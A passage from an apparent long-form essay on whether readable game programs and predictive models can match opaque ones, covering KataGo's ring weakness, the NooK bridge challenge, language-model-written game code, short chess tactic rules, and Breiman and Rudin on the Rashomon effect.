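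In the forum discussion, RobertJasiek objected that Wu's account was guesswork because nobody had worked out what the network was computing. Wu agreed that it wasn't proven. Wang and colleagues found some support for it inside the network. They compared positions in which a single stone determined whether a ring was closed, and found that a few groups of activations in one layer changed sharply. Training on rings changed the same activations in a similar way. They caution that the cause may lie in earlier layers.

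This partly readable output showed the fault but not how serious it was. Rings are rare in normal play, and until the attacker succeeded, nobody knew that an opponent could produce them at will. Wu added ring positions to the training only after the attack.

A hand-written program would probably not have made this mistake. Counting the liberties of a string takes a few lines of code that mark each point as counted, and a programmer can check that the code works for rings. But KataGo already received correct liberty counts from such code as inputs and still misjudged the rings, so readable inputs don't guarantee that a network will use them properly.

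Wang and colleagues built another position that Black can always win by following a short rule. Black has several separate groups. If White moves between two of them, Black connects those two; otherwise, Black connects any two. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games.

Hand-written Go programs also had weaknesses that players exploited. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, Go Intellect won the 1994 World Computer Go Championship, then lost all three of its games against young players despite a 15-stone handicap. People who know a program's weaknesses can give it much larger handicaps than other players can, according to the same article. Go Intellect's losses are less surprising than KataGo's, however, because Go Intellect was weak in general.

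A developer can check the terms in a hand-written evaluation, but not ideas that nobody thought to include. Chess players also exploited weaknesses in programs with hand-written evaluations, as Nakamura did against Rybka and Kasparov did against Deep Blue in 1996.

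## Bridge: what NooK's win over eight champions showed

In March 2022 the French company NukkAI held a challenge in Paris in which its program NooK outscored eight world champions at one part of bridge. Supporters called NooK a "white box", meaning a program whose decisions people can follow. If they were right, NooK is a rare recent case of a readable program beating the best human players. The scores leave little doubt that NooK won, but its readability is much harder to judge because NukkAI has published only some of its methods.

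### Eight champions and two robots

Bridge has four players in two partnerships, and each player holds 13 cards. In the auction, the partnerships compete to name the contract, which is the number of tricks one side undertakes to win. One player from that side, the declarer, then plays both their own hand and their partner's, which lies face up and is called the dummy. The other two players defend. The declarer sees 26 cards and has to work out how the other 26 are split between the defenders, out of about 10.4 million possible ways.

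The Paris challenge had no auction. Every contract was three no trumps, which requires nine tricks without a trump suit, according to The Telegraph's *How AI Learned to Win at Bridge*. Brogan, in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, explains that each champion played as declarer against two robots that had won many computer competitions. NooK then played the same deals against the same robots. *Bridge to Explainable AI* reports that NooK scored higher in 67 of the 80 sets of ten deals. The Telegraph gives the total scores as 6,147 for NooK and 5,238 for the champions.

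Playing the same deals removes most of the luck of the cards. If each set had been a coin toss, NooK would have won about 40 of them, give or take four or five, so chance can't explain its 67 wins.

### Choosing a card without seeing the hands

Strong bridge programs usually choose their cards by sampling. They deal the hidden cards at random many times, keeping only deals that fit the bidding and play so far. For each deal, a double dummy solver works out how many tricks the declarer would win if everyone could see all four hands. The program then plays the card with the best average result. This resembles the playouts of Go programs, except that each sample ends in perfect play instead of random play.

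*The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) illustrates a flaw in the method with a suit in which the dummy has K-J-10-7 and the declarer has A-9-8-6. The only important missing card is the queen. The declarer can capture it in either defender's hand but has to guess which, so the chance of winning all four tricks is about a half. The solver is given the queen's location, so it captures the queen every time. A program that averages the solver's results therefore values the suit at four tricks.

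NukkAI's search, called αμ, makes the declarer play the same cards in every deal that looks the same from the declarer's seat. It keeps a list of results for each line of play, with 1 for a contract made and 0 for one lost. Suppose the contract depends on the queen and the program considers just two deals:

| Line of play | Queen on the left | Queen on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for the queen on the left | 1 | 0 | ½ |
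| Play for the queen on the right | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| What the ordinary method assumes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These lists are fairly easy to read. Bridge players also compare plays by which card layouts each one wins against, so a program could show its list as a reason for its choice.

Cazenave and Ventos compared αμ with the ordinary method on 500 finely balanced deals, always in three no trumps and with the same defenders. With 20 sampled deals per decision, the ordinary method scored 60.2%, while αμ scored 63.0% looking two of the declarer's moves ahead and 62.0% looking three ahead. With 40 samples, the ordinary method scored 62.4%, while αμ scored 62.4% looking two moves ahead and 63.2% looking three ahead. The largest gain was 14 deals in 500, so the improvement is small and not very certain. Cazenave, Legras and Ventos later made the search faster in *Optimizing αμ* (2021).

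### A rule learned from examples

In inductive logic programming, developers supply labelled examples and a vocabulary of concepts, and the computer looks for rules in that vocabulary that fit the labels. *The Game of Bridge* (Legras, Rouveirol and Ventos, 2018) applied it to a decision in the auction. Bridge players count 4 points for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack, and usually need 12 points to make the first bid. With 11, experts sometimes bid and sometimes pass. Four experts each labelled about a thousand or more such hands with what they would do.

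The vocabulary included the length of each suit and the player's position at the table. A learning program called Aleph took a hand that the expert had bid on, listed everything the vocabulary could express about it, and searched for shorter descriptions that also fitted other hands. It accepted a rule only if the rule wrongly covered at most five hands on which the expert had passed. Then it set aside the hands the rule explained and started again with another hand.

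One of the rules it found was this:

*Bid if the other three players have passed and you have at least four spades.*

One hand had A-10-6-4 of spades, Q-3-2 of hearts, K-Q-10-2 of diamonds and 9-6 of clubs. With 11 points and four spades, a player should bid under the rule after three passes, and the expert did. The rule covered 42 hands that the expert had bid on and four that he had passed. Aleph had rediscovered from the examples what bridge players call the "rule of 15", under which they bid if their points plus their number of spades total at least 15.

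Anyone can apply a rule like that at the table, but the experts thought only three of a set of 12 rules were excellent. They found the rest uninformative, including two they called ridiculous. The learned models agreed with the experts about 82% of the time. For comparison, one expert who labelled the same hands twice, some months apart, agreed with himself only 88% of the time. Another expert approved nearly all of a decision tree learned from his choices, although he had not been able to explain clearly how he made them.

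### What NukkAI disclosed about NooK

Brogan says NooK is based on probabilistic inductive logic programming, which combines learned rules with probabilities. NukkAI's papers show how probabilities can help a declarer, but they use rules written by people. In Li, Thépaut and Ventos (2020), *Reducing incompleteness in the game of Bridge using PLP*, the program starts by assuming that each hidden card is equally likely to be in either defender's hand. It then updates those probabilities based on the first card a defender plays. Suppose a defender with both the king and the queen of a suit always leads the king. If that defender leads the queen, the chance that they also hold the king drops from a half to zero. The researchers chose five such rules themselves.

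So the published work on rule-learning covered the auction, which the challenge left out, and the work on card play used search or hand-written rules. None of these papers shows a program learning readable rules for the task NooK performed in Paris.

Press accounts also describe a neural component. Vanian (2022), in *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*, calls NooK "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines deep learning with older, rule-based methods. The Telegraph describes the learning part as trial and error over countless games. *Bridge to Explainable AI* notes that the developers had not revealed how NooK worked. Based on press reports and NukkAI's papers, it guesses instead that experts divided bridge hands into types, and that a separate neural network for each type learned to copy the solver's choices without seeing the hidden cards. NooK would have used these networks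 for the first few tricks, when there were too many possibilities to search, and switched to logic and sampling later.

If that guess is right, the label "white box" fits NooK least well at the start of a deal, when a declarer normally plans the whole hand. The network's choice at the first trick would be as opaque as a move by AlphaZero, though a list of possible layouts might explain its play at the eighth.

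### The dispute over what NooK won

Stephen Muggleton, a professor at Imperial College London, called the result "a fundamental breakthrough in the application of white box AI". He told Brogan that such systems use logic and probabilities as people do and can explain their decisions, which black-box programs can't readily do. Muggleton had introduced probabilistic inductive logic programming and developed it with his research group over twenty years, so he knew the method well but wasn't a neutral judge. Véronique Ventos, NukkAI's co-founder, said in IoT World Today's *AI-Powered Robot Beats World Bridge Champions* that neural networks "do not provide explanations that a human can understand", whereas NukkAI used "hybrid methods". "Hybrid" is a more cautious term than "white box" because a hybrid system can contain a neural network.

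Noam Brown, then a researcher at Meta who worked on AI for games, objected that NooK had not beaten champions at bridge. In posts quoted by Vanian, he pointed out that it didn't bid, which he considered the hardest part, and that it played with fixed robots instead of people, who adapt. Tom Townsend, The Telegraph's bridge correspondent, was more impressed. He would have bet on the humans, but he agreed that computers were far from mastering the game once bidding was included. NooK also never had to defend, which requires cooperating with a partner whose cards are hidden.

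The fixed robots may have helped NooK more than they helped the champions. In the suit with the missing queen, the defenders have five cards between them. Defenders often play their small cards in an order that shows their partner how many they hold. A robot that always does this also shows the number to any declarer who knows its habits. If the declarer learns that one defender started with three of the five cards, that defender has the queen three times out of five, which is better than an even guess. A program that had practised against the same robots could gain many small advantages like this. It isn't clear how much of NooK's lead came from them.

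Brown was right that NooK had mastered only part of bridge. But a program can be readable or opaque at declarer play alone, so the challenge could still have been good evidence about the trade-off between explainability and strength if NukkAI had compared NooK with the right opponent.

### The comparison that was missing

Every declarer in the challenge already played the same deals in the same contract against the same defenders. To measure how readability affects playing strength, NukkAI needed to add an opaque declarer, such as a neural network with about as much development and thinking time as NooK. An ordinary sampling program would also have been a useful addition, because if it had outscored the champions too, NooK's rules would explain little of its win. None of the published accounts reports a score for either kind of program.

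NooK's explanations needed a separate test. NukkAI could have shown people NooK's reasons for some of its plays and asked them to predict its next card in new deals, then compared them with people who had seen only the cards. It could also have tested whether the reasons were faithful by changing a fact that an explanation relied on and checking whether NooK's play changed. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Brogan's article describes explaining the program's decisions to other players as something the researchers would test later, when they turned to bidding. Thomas Bessis, one of the champions, told The Telegraph that at times "we don't understand why the AI is playing better than us".

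NukkAI did publish a small comparison of readable and opaque models before the challenge, for a single decision in the auction. In Ventos, Braun and colleagues (2020), *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model in the Game of Bridge*, an opponent opens with four spades, the player's partner doubles, and the player must either pass or bid. The researchers found the better choice for each of 961 hands by dealing the other cards 1,000 times and solving every deal. They then trained several models on about 800 of the hands and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 50 different random splits:

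| Model | Average size | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22 nodes | 89.8% |
| Decision tree, simpler vocabulary | 16 nodes | 87.3% |
| Rules, simpler vocabulary | 20 rules | 88.2% |
| Rules, simpler vocabulary and faster search | 6 rules | 83.5% |
| Random forest | 100 trees, about 242 nodes each | 86.8% |

A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, so a person can't easily follow it. The best readable model beat the forest by 3 percentage points. However, the readable models could use bridge concepts such as points and suit lengths, while the forest worked from a simpler description of the cards. In the 2018 study, rule learners beat an ordinary statistical classifier that was given only the cards, but did poorly when they too were given only the cards. This suggests that the concepts made the difference, and that an opaque model with the same concepts might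 have done just as well.

Among the readable models, the six rules are much easier to remember than the 20 but were right about 5 percentage points less often. Bridge experts got a better result by rewriting one of the learned trees as five short rules, the first of which was to bid with no spades. These gave the right answer for 90.6% of the hands, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the table because it includes hands that had been used to learn the tree.

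### Bidding, and bridge since the challenge

Readability matters more in bidding than in most games, because players must be able to explain to their opponents what their bids mean. Older programs relied on rules that people wrote. Matthew Ginsberg's 2001 paper *GIB* mentions about 3,000 rules for his program and about 7,300 for its rival Meadowlark Bridge.

Neural networks can invent their own bids instead. Yeh and Lin's *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) trained one network to bid freely and another that had to use the opening bids of Standard American, a common human system. Both did better than WBridge5, a champion program, when the opponents always passed. The free network did best, so the human bids seem to have reduced accuracy somewhat. But people designed those bids for auctions in which the opponents also bid, which the test didn't include.

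A network's bids can sometimes be explained. *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (2020) describes a network that learned its own bidding system. The researchers examined the hands on which it made each opening bid and produced a table like those in bridge books. For instance, the network opened one club with 10 or more points, while Standard American requires 12 points and at least three clubs. An opponent could use such a table, although it describes what the bids mean and not how the network chose them.

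Since the challenge, Ventos has worked on the problem of predictable opponents. In *Opponent-Model Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2024) propose ways to calculate good strategies from what a player knows about how an opponent plays, including strategies that remain sound if that knowledge is imperfect. This could help separate skill at declarer play from skill at exploiting particular robots, but the work doesn't include a new match against champions.

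No bridge program seems to have beaten champions at the whole game by late 2026, leaving aside programs written by language models. Neural networks have beaten champions at Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws. The program learned from 163 million games against itself and used a second network to guess the hidden pieces.

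## Game-playing code written by language models

Chinook's developers spent five years on its hand-tuned weights, and around 200 people contributed to Stockfish. A language model can now write an evaluation function as ordinary program code and revise it over thousands of versions with very little human work. If readable programs have often lost because nobody finished them, as seemed likely for BKG and Facón, automating this work should close part of the gap in strength.

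Most of the research uses some version of the same loop:

1. The language model receives the rules of the game, an existing program and its recent results, and writes a changed version.
2. A computer runs the new version and discards it if it crashes or breaks the rules.
3. The new version plays games against a set of opponents.
4. The system stores it with its score and picks a promising program, usually a high-scoring one, as the starting point for the next change.
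5. Once a program beats its opponents reliably, it becomes an opponent itself.

Stockfish's developers worked in much the same way, except that people proposed the changes. The loop rewards only wins, so nothing in it pushes the model to write short or clear code.

### Writing the rules as well as the evaluation

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write a playable copy of a game in Python, using records of a few random games and a description of the rules. Tests checked whether the copy agreed with the records at every move, and the model revised the code until it passed every test or the attempts ran out. Monte Carlo tree search then used the copy to look ahead.

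The model also wrote evaluation functions, so that the search didn't have to play every game to the end with random moves. It did not revise them, because the records contain what a move does but not how good a position is, which left no correct answers to test an evaluation against. The model wrote several evaluations, and the researchers used the one that did best in a tournament.

These programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model that chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. The researchers had invented four of the games, so those four could not have been in the model's training data. The result is weak evidence about whether readability reduces playing strength, though, because Gemini is a general-purpose model with no specific training in these games.

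A copy of a game can also pass its tests and still be wrong. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small game with a tie-break rule that decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent programs. A program without the rule can pass every test on a sample of random games. Such a program scored 0.404 per game over 4,800 games against one with the full rules, while two complete programs scored about 0.495 against each other. Aguilar Martín gives the expected harm as

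danger = cost × (1 − r)^N

where the cost is what the missing rule loses per game (0.091 here), r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of random games in the test. With r at 0.025, ten test games would all miss the rule 78% of the time, and a hundred would miss it 8% of the time. Showing the model more examples did not help it work out the missing rule. But a person who compared the code with the rulebook could notice the omission, which would be far harder with a network's weights.

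### Strategies as commented code

Hennes, Li and colleagues made readability an explicit aim in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (March 2026). Their system replaces the neural networks in an established training method with commented Python programs. One of their test games was 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors. A player who throws at random breaks even on average against anyone, so the skill lies in spotting patterns in an opponent's throws without becoming predictable.

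In each round, the programs written so far play one another, and a calculation finds the mixture of them that is hardest to beat. The language model reads the code of the programs in that mixture, or a summary of it, and writes a program to beat them. In one version of the method, the model can revise a losing program up to ten times. After 20 rounds, the final mixture played 43 hand-written programs from past rock-paper-scissors competitions. The last column below is the average result minus the worst loss to any single opponent.

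| Strategy | Average result | Worst loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written code, after reading opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Written code, after reading summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| Written code, from a large evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Language model predicting each throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Trained neural network | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

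The best program written by a language model came within four points of the language model that predicted each throw, which is less than the variation between runs. The program far outscored the trained network, but that network did worse than random throws would have, so it poorly represents opaque strategies. In earlier research, an older and larger language model had scored 155.2.

The language model wrote better strategies after reading its opponents' source code than after reading summaries of it, although the results varied a good deal between runs. A summary can easily leave out a detail that decides a match, and a person who relied on the summary would miss that detail too. Comments in the code carry a similar risk because the model also wrote them. A reader can check a comment against the lines it describes, but has no comparable way to check a verbal explanation of a network's move.

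### Evolving search and evaluation together

Rock-paper-scissors has no positions to evaluate, so a study from September 2026 is more relevant to chess and Go. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues ran the loop on 50 games at once with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs in this way. The language model wrote one search algorithm for all the games and, for each game, separate code that suggests moves and evaluates positions. Each of five independent runs tried about 6,400 programs and used about $5,400 of language-model output at list prices.

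To judge the two parts separately, the researchers tested every new evaluation inside the same standard search. They scored a new search m, using evaluation k, by

gain = (F(m, k) − F(standard, k)) / (best possible result − F(standard, k))

where F is the average result. If the standard search averages 0.2, the new one 0.6 and a perfect player 1, the gain is 0.4 / 0.8, or half of the available improvement.

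Afterwards, the researchers trained a small neural network for each of ten games and compared it with the written code, first without search and then with both using the evolved search. They also played the written code against a dedicated program for each game. The table shows the written code's average score over the five runs in the eight board games. With search, each side ran 1,600 simulations per move, each following one line of play to a new position. A player wins Gomoku by making a row of five stones and Hex by making a chain across the board.

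| Game | Against the network, no search | Against the network, with search | Against a dedicated program at its entry-level setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 99.2% | 81.2% | 4.7% (Stockfish) |
| Draughts | 40.0% | 55.0% | 1.1% (Kingsrow) |
| Othello | 95.9% | 96.3% | 39.6% (Egaroucid) |
| Gomoku | 100% | 100% | 3.6% (a Gomoku program) |
| Shogi | 99.6% | 100% | 0.1% (YaneuraOu) |
| Hex, 13×13 | 100% | 100% | 0% (KataHex) |
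| Go, 9×9 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 9.6% (KataGo) |
| Go, 13×13 | 98.1% | 100% | 2.2% (KataGo) |

The written code beat the networks in nearly every pairing. The network won at draughts when neither side searched, and with search it also beat the code in a few runs of chess and draughts. In the card game Hearts, the network with search averaged 57% against the written code with search.

The dedicated programs were much stronger. Across searches of 100 to 1,600 simulations, the model-written code scored an average of 32% to 41% in Othello, at most 10% in 9×9 Go and at most 7% in chess. By the Elo formula, 41% is a gap of about 65 points and 7% a gap of about 450. When Egaroucid and Stockfish were set one level higher, the code scored nothing against either. The exception was 9×9 Go, where the code reached 11.6% against KataGo's highest setting in the study, slightly more than against the lowest, though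 the difference is well within the margin of error.

### What beating a small network proves

The networks in this comparison were small, and Li and colleagues describe them as compact and not comparable to AlphaZero's. The main layers of the board-game networks had about 300,000 weights, while Stockfish's first network had more than 10 million.

The weakness is clearest in chess. The network gave nearly the same score to many quiet positions, so the search had no basis for choosing between them. Every match between the network with search and the network without it was tied because the games ended in repetition. If search doesn't improve play, the evaluation is poor, whether or not people can read it. The evolved search may also have given the written code an advantage, since the two had developed together.

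KataGo has a better network, and at its entry-level setting it plays straight from that network without looking ahead. The written code ran 1,600 simulations per move and still lost about 90% of the games on the small board. KataHex, set up the same way, won every game of Hex. Readable code therefore beat a weak network but lost to strong ones, and comparing it with only the weak network would have been very misleading.

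The losses to dedicated programs don't prove that readable code has reached its limit. In Othello, the opponent, Egaroucid, uses pattern tables, so its evaluation is also decomposable. Its advantage is more likely to come from its training and search than from opacity. In chess, the loop tested each candidate in only 103 games, with 40 simulations per move. The researchers were also mainly looking for a better search, and used the evaluations to test it. Spending the whole budget on chess evaluation and tuning the weights on millions of positions would probably give better results, though it is unclear how much better.

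### Finding faults by reading the code

The five runs produced Othello programs that varied widely in strength. With 1,600 simulations, the best scored 86% against Egaroucid's entry-level setting and the worst scored 0%. The researchers read the code to find out why the results differed.

The best program converts the sum of its terms, s, to a value between −1 and 1 with the function tanh(0.005s). Totals of 100 and 200 become 0.46 and 0.76, which a search can easily tell apart. The worst program multiplied its total by too large a number before applying tanh. If the factor were 0.05, for example, the same totals would become 0.9999 and 1.0000, and the search could barely distinguish a good position from a much better one. That program scored 37% with 100 simulations and 0% with 800. A third program switched abruptly from positional terms to counting discs when ten squares were left, the kind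 of sharp boundary that had caused problems for Berliner in backgammon.

Unlike NooK, the bridge programs had to bid. One of them gave suit bids a positive value with no upper limit, so it kept bidding until it reached contracts it couldn't make, and it lost more than 5,000 points a deal against WBridge5. A chess program reduced its evaluation as moves passed without a capture or a pawn move, because the rules allow a draw after 50 such moves. With deeper search, this penalty made it avoid slow winning plans and repeat positions instead.

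These explanations point to particular lines of code, so a programmer can test them by changing those lines and replaying the match. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones cannot be traced to particular lines.

Reading a formula doesn't always reveal its effect, however. The evolved search that performed most consistently explores more widely when there are more legal moves, by a factor of 1 + 0.05 ln(number of moves). This factor is easy to calculate, at 1.18 for 35 moves and 1.28 for 250. But when the researchers removed the search's components one at a time, the results with written evaluations were mixed, and they concluded that the components probably work together. Ed Schröder had the same difficulty with his pawn terms.

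### Strategies of 1,700 lines

A fault in one line of code is easy to understand once somebody has found it, but the programs can be long. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) describes strategies of 500 to 1,700 lines for a simulated contest at sea, in which two teams of three boats try to capture each other's flag. The researchers' early attempts to train strategies by reinforcement learning had not beaten hand-written ones, so they had a language model rewrite four hand-written strategies.

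The system tested each new version in three games against every opponent, but the scores were almost useless for finding the best version. Their correlation with scores from 20 to 40 games was only 0.11. This is unsurprising, since the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 29 percentage points after three games. The system therefore gave promising versions 20 games against each opponent. It also added each new champion to the set of opponents and gave extra weight to whichever opponent the champion did worst against.

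After 400 rounds, the strategies won 68% of their games against ten test opponents, compared with 56% and 50% for two other systems that used the same language model. Against the five opponents they had not played during the search, the strategies won 62%, compared with 34% and 31% for the other systems. One evolved strategy came first in the hardware round-robin of an international competition and third in the simulated event.

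The researchers say that their method preserves the interpretable structure of hand-written code. They identified several new tactics in the resulting code, including a short look-ahead search and a rule that stops boats from changing roles too often, so it was not opaque in the way a large network is. Understanding the whole program is much harder. At ten seconds a line, a person would need nearly five hours just to read 1,700 lines once, before working out how the parts affect one another. Such a program can be decomposable in Lipton's terms, but nobody could simulate it in their head.

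Selecting programs by their results probably makes this worse, because the model can leave in old code that no longer does anything without losing games. Li and colleagues rejected programs longer than 100,000 characters, but that limit protected the compiler and the storage, and would still allow about 2,500 lines of 40 characters. A language model could propose cuts as readily as additions, and match results could be used to choose which cuts to keep, as they were for Stockfish's hand-written evaluation.

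Researchers could measure how well people understand a long program by having them study its code and then predict its moves in new positions, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with statistical models.

### Short rules for chess tactics

At the other extreme, Krishnan and Martens (2022) studied rules of only a few lines in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*. They didn't use a language model. They took seven patterns that PAL, a rule-learning program from 1992, had learned from examples, and turned each into a rule that suggests moves. For example, the fork rule applies when a piece can move to a square from which it attacks both the enemy king and another piece.

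The rules played no games. Krishnan and Martens applied them to 325,830 positions from online games and measured how far the suggested moves fell short of a chess program's own choices. If a rule's first three suggestions are worse than the program's best move by e₁, e₂ and e₃, its divergence in that position is

e₁ + 0.63e₂ + 0.5e₃

and lower is better. They used two programs as judges, Stockfish 14 and a version of Maia, which imitates human players and here represented a near-beginner rated about 1100. Both looked only one move ahead.

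| Rule | Positions where it applies | Divergence from Stockfish | Divergence from Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Discovered threat | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Pin | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
| Check | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Skewer | 22% | 748 | 5.4 |
| Discovered check | About 0% | 339 | 18.6 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

Five of the seven rules did better than random moves when evaluated with Maia, but all seven did worse when evaluated with Stockfish. Krishnan and Martens concluded that the rules resemble a beginner, which is generous given these figures. The measure may be unfair to the rules, because it sums the errors of up to three suggestions, and a fork or a check tends to arise in positions where a wrong move does more damage. Even so, there is no evidence in these figures that the rules would help a strong player.

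The rule for a pin suggests why. It requires a bishop, rook or queen to move to a square from which it attacks an enemy piece that cannot move because its own king is behind it. The rule does not check whether another enemy piece can capture the attacker. A programmer could add that condition, and others for recaptures and for bigger threats elsewhere on the board. The suggestions would presumably improve, but the rule would become longer and harder to remember.

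## Credit, criminal justice and medicine: simple models against complex ones

The short rules for chess tactics did worse than random moves in Stockfish's evaluation. But in lending, criminal justice and medicine, rules almost as short have often predicted about as well as large opaque models. The task there is usually to predict something about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay, from a table whose columns have plain meanings. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued since 2001 about how often a readable model can match an opaque one on such data, and the answer helps explain why chess turned out differently.

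### Breiman's dilemma and Hoadley's scorecard

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) gave the conflict between simplicity and accuracy a name, the "Occam dilemma". Leo Breiman had helped to invent a standard method for growing decision trees and then developed random forests, which take a vote among many trees. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The forest made fewer errors on all ten data sets he tried, including these six:

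| Data | Errors, single tree | Errors, forest |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Soybean | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Breiman also compared a forest with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The data described 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Logistic regression with all 19 columns misclassified 17.4% of patients, and the forest misclassified 12.3%. Predicting survival for every patient would have misclassified 20.6%.

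The forest identified two of the columns as important. When Breiman ran logistic regression on just one of them, the error was 15.7%, lower than with all 19 columns, and the model misclassified only about five more of the 155 patients than the forest did. That figure slightly understates the one-column model's error, because he chose the column after the forest had used all the data. Still, much of the simple model's disadvantage came from using the wrong columns, and the opaque model helped him find a better one. Breiman advised building the most accurate model possible and then extracting information from it, which amounts to post-hoc explanation.

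Bruce Hoadley disagreed in a comment published with Breiman's paper. He worked at Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company now called FICO, which had used readable models called scorecards since the 1960s. A scorecard divides each variable into ranges and gives each range a number of points. An applicant might get 40 points for no missed payments in the past six months, 15 for one and 0 for more than one. The applicant's score is the total.

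A scorecard is an example of an additive model:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here b is a constant, each x is one column of the table, and each f is a curve or a list of points for that column alone. Shannon's weighted sum is the special case in which every f is a straight line. Curves make a big difference for a column such as age, because the risk of being arrested again falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot represent.

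Hoadley built what he called the Fat Scorecard, with 162 weights for 27 characteristics of a borrower. He expected adjustments for particular groups of customers to improve it, but none did. The Fat Scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had already trained on the same data. It also did better than a thinner, more traditional scorecard on data from one, two and three years later.

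Hoadley gave no accuracy figures, and the data belonged to his company, so his account is hard to check. Like Stockfish 11's evaluation, the Fat Scorecard could be broken into parts but was too large to keep in mind. Only one of its weights was statistically significant on its own, so the data provided little information about most of them individually, even though the total score predicted well.

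Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception, and that accuracy comes first in credit rating and stock prediction. He described a money manager whose group picked stocks with large neural networks. To explain the networks to clients, the group fitted simple trees to their outputs and showed clients the trees, which kept the clients happy.

### Why many models fit about equally well

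Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks Hoadley described the normal case. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called the general trade-off a myth. Her claim applies to properly prepared data in a table with meaningful columns, where complex methods often do no better than much simpler ones.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy partly because he compared forests with poor simple models. His trees came from a 1984 method that chooses one split at a time without optimising the whole tree. Computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large tables. Rudin also counts additive models as simple if they fit on a sheet of paper, while Breiman seems to have had mainly linear models and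 his own trees in mind.

Rudin's main argument starts from an observation of Breiman's. If an analyst has 30 columns and wants a formula that uses five, there are about 140,000 sets to choose from, and usually many of them give errors within 1% of the best. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people describe the same crime differently. He took it as a reason to distrust anyone who claims to have found the true formula. Rudin concludes, more hopefully, that if many models are about equally good, some of them are probably simple.

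Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is close to the lowest possible:

Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, and θ is how much extra error the analyst will accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to the Rashomon set.

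For a small invented example, take 800 past loans and three warning signs. Each of the eight combinations of signs has 100 borrowers:

| Missed a payment | Card near its limit | New account | Defaults per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 20 |
| No | No | Yes | 35 |
| No | Yes | No | 40 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 51 |
| Yes | No | No | 49 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 65 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80 |

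A model predicts default or repayment for each row, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. The best one predicts default when a borrower has at least two warning signs, and it is wrong for 288 loans, or 36%. Reversing its prediction in either of the two middle rows adds two errors, while reversing it in any other row adds at least 20. If θ is one percentage point, or eight loans, the Rashomon set contains four models, and the Rashomon ratio is 4/256, or 1.6%.

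One of those four models reverses both middle rows. It predicts default for everyone who has missed a payment and ignores the other two columns. It is wrong for 292 loans, or 36.5%, so a lender could use one column instead of three with almost no loss of accuracy.

Now suppose the outcomes were nearly certain, with 95 defaults in each row where the best model predicts default and five in each of the others. The best model would then be wrong on only 40 loans, and the rule about missed payments on 220. No other model would come within eight errors of the best, so the Rashomon set would contain only the best model.

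The simple rule did well in the first version because the outcomes were noisy. Borrowers who looked the same on paper often behaved differently. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the way analysts train models leads to larger Rashomon ratios when data are noisier. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in a class that are about equally good. In Rudin's explanation, complex models do badly on new cases when the data are noisy, so the analyst switches to a simpler class of models, which has a larger ratio.

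Breiman's table roughly fits this account. The forest eliminated nearly three quarters of the single tree's errors on pictures of letters, which have definite answers. It barely helped in identifying who has diabetes, which nobody can be sure of from a few measurements. The glass data fit less well, since the error was high and the forest still reduced it by more than eight percentage points.

A large Rashomon set also doesn't guarantee that any model in it is readable. Semenova and colleagues assume in their proofs that simple models can closely approximate the complex ones. A chess developer could train a hundred networks of equal strength and find none that a person could read. A large set is more useful as a hint that a simple model is worth searching for. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several different methods on the same data. If they all score about the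 same, the set is probably large.

### Three rules against COMPAS

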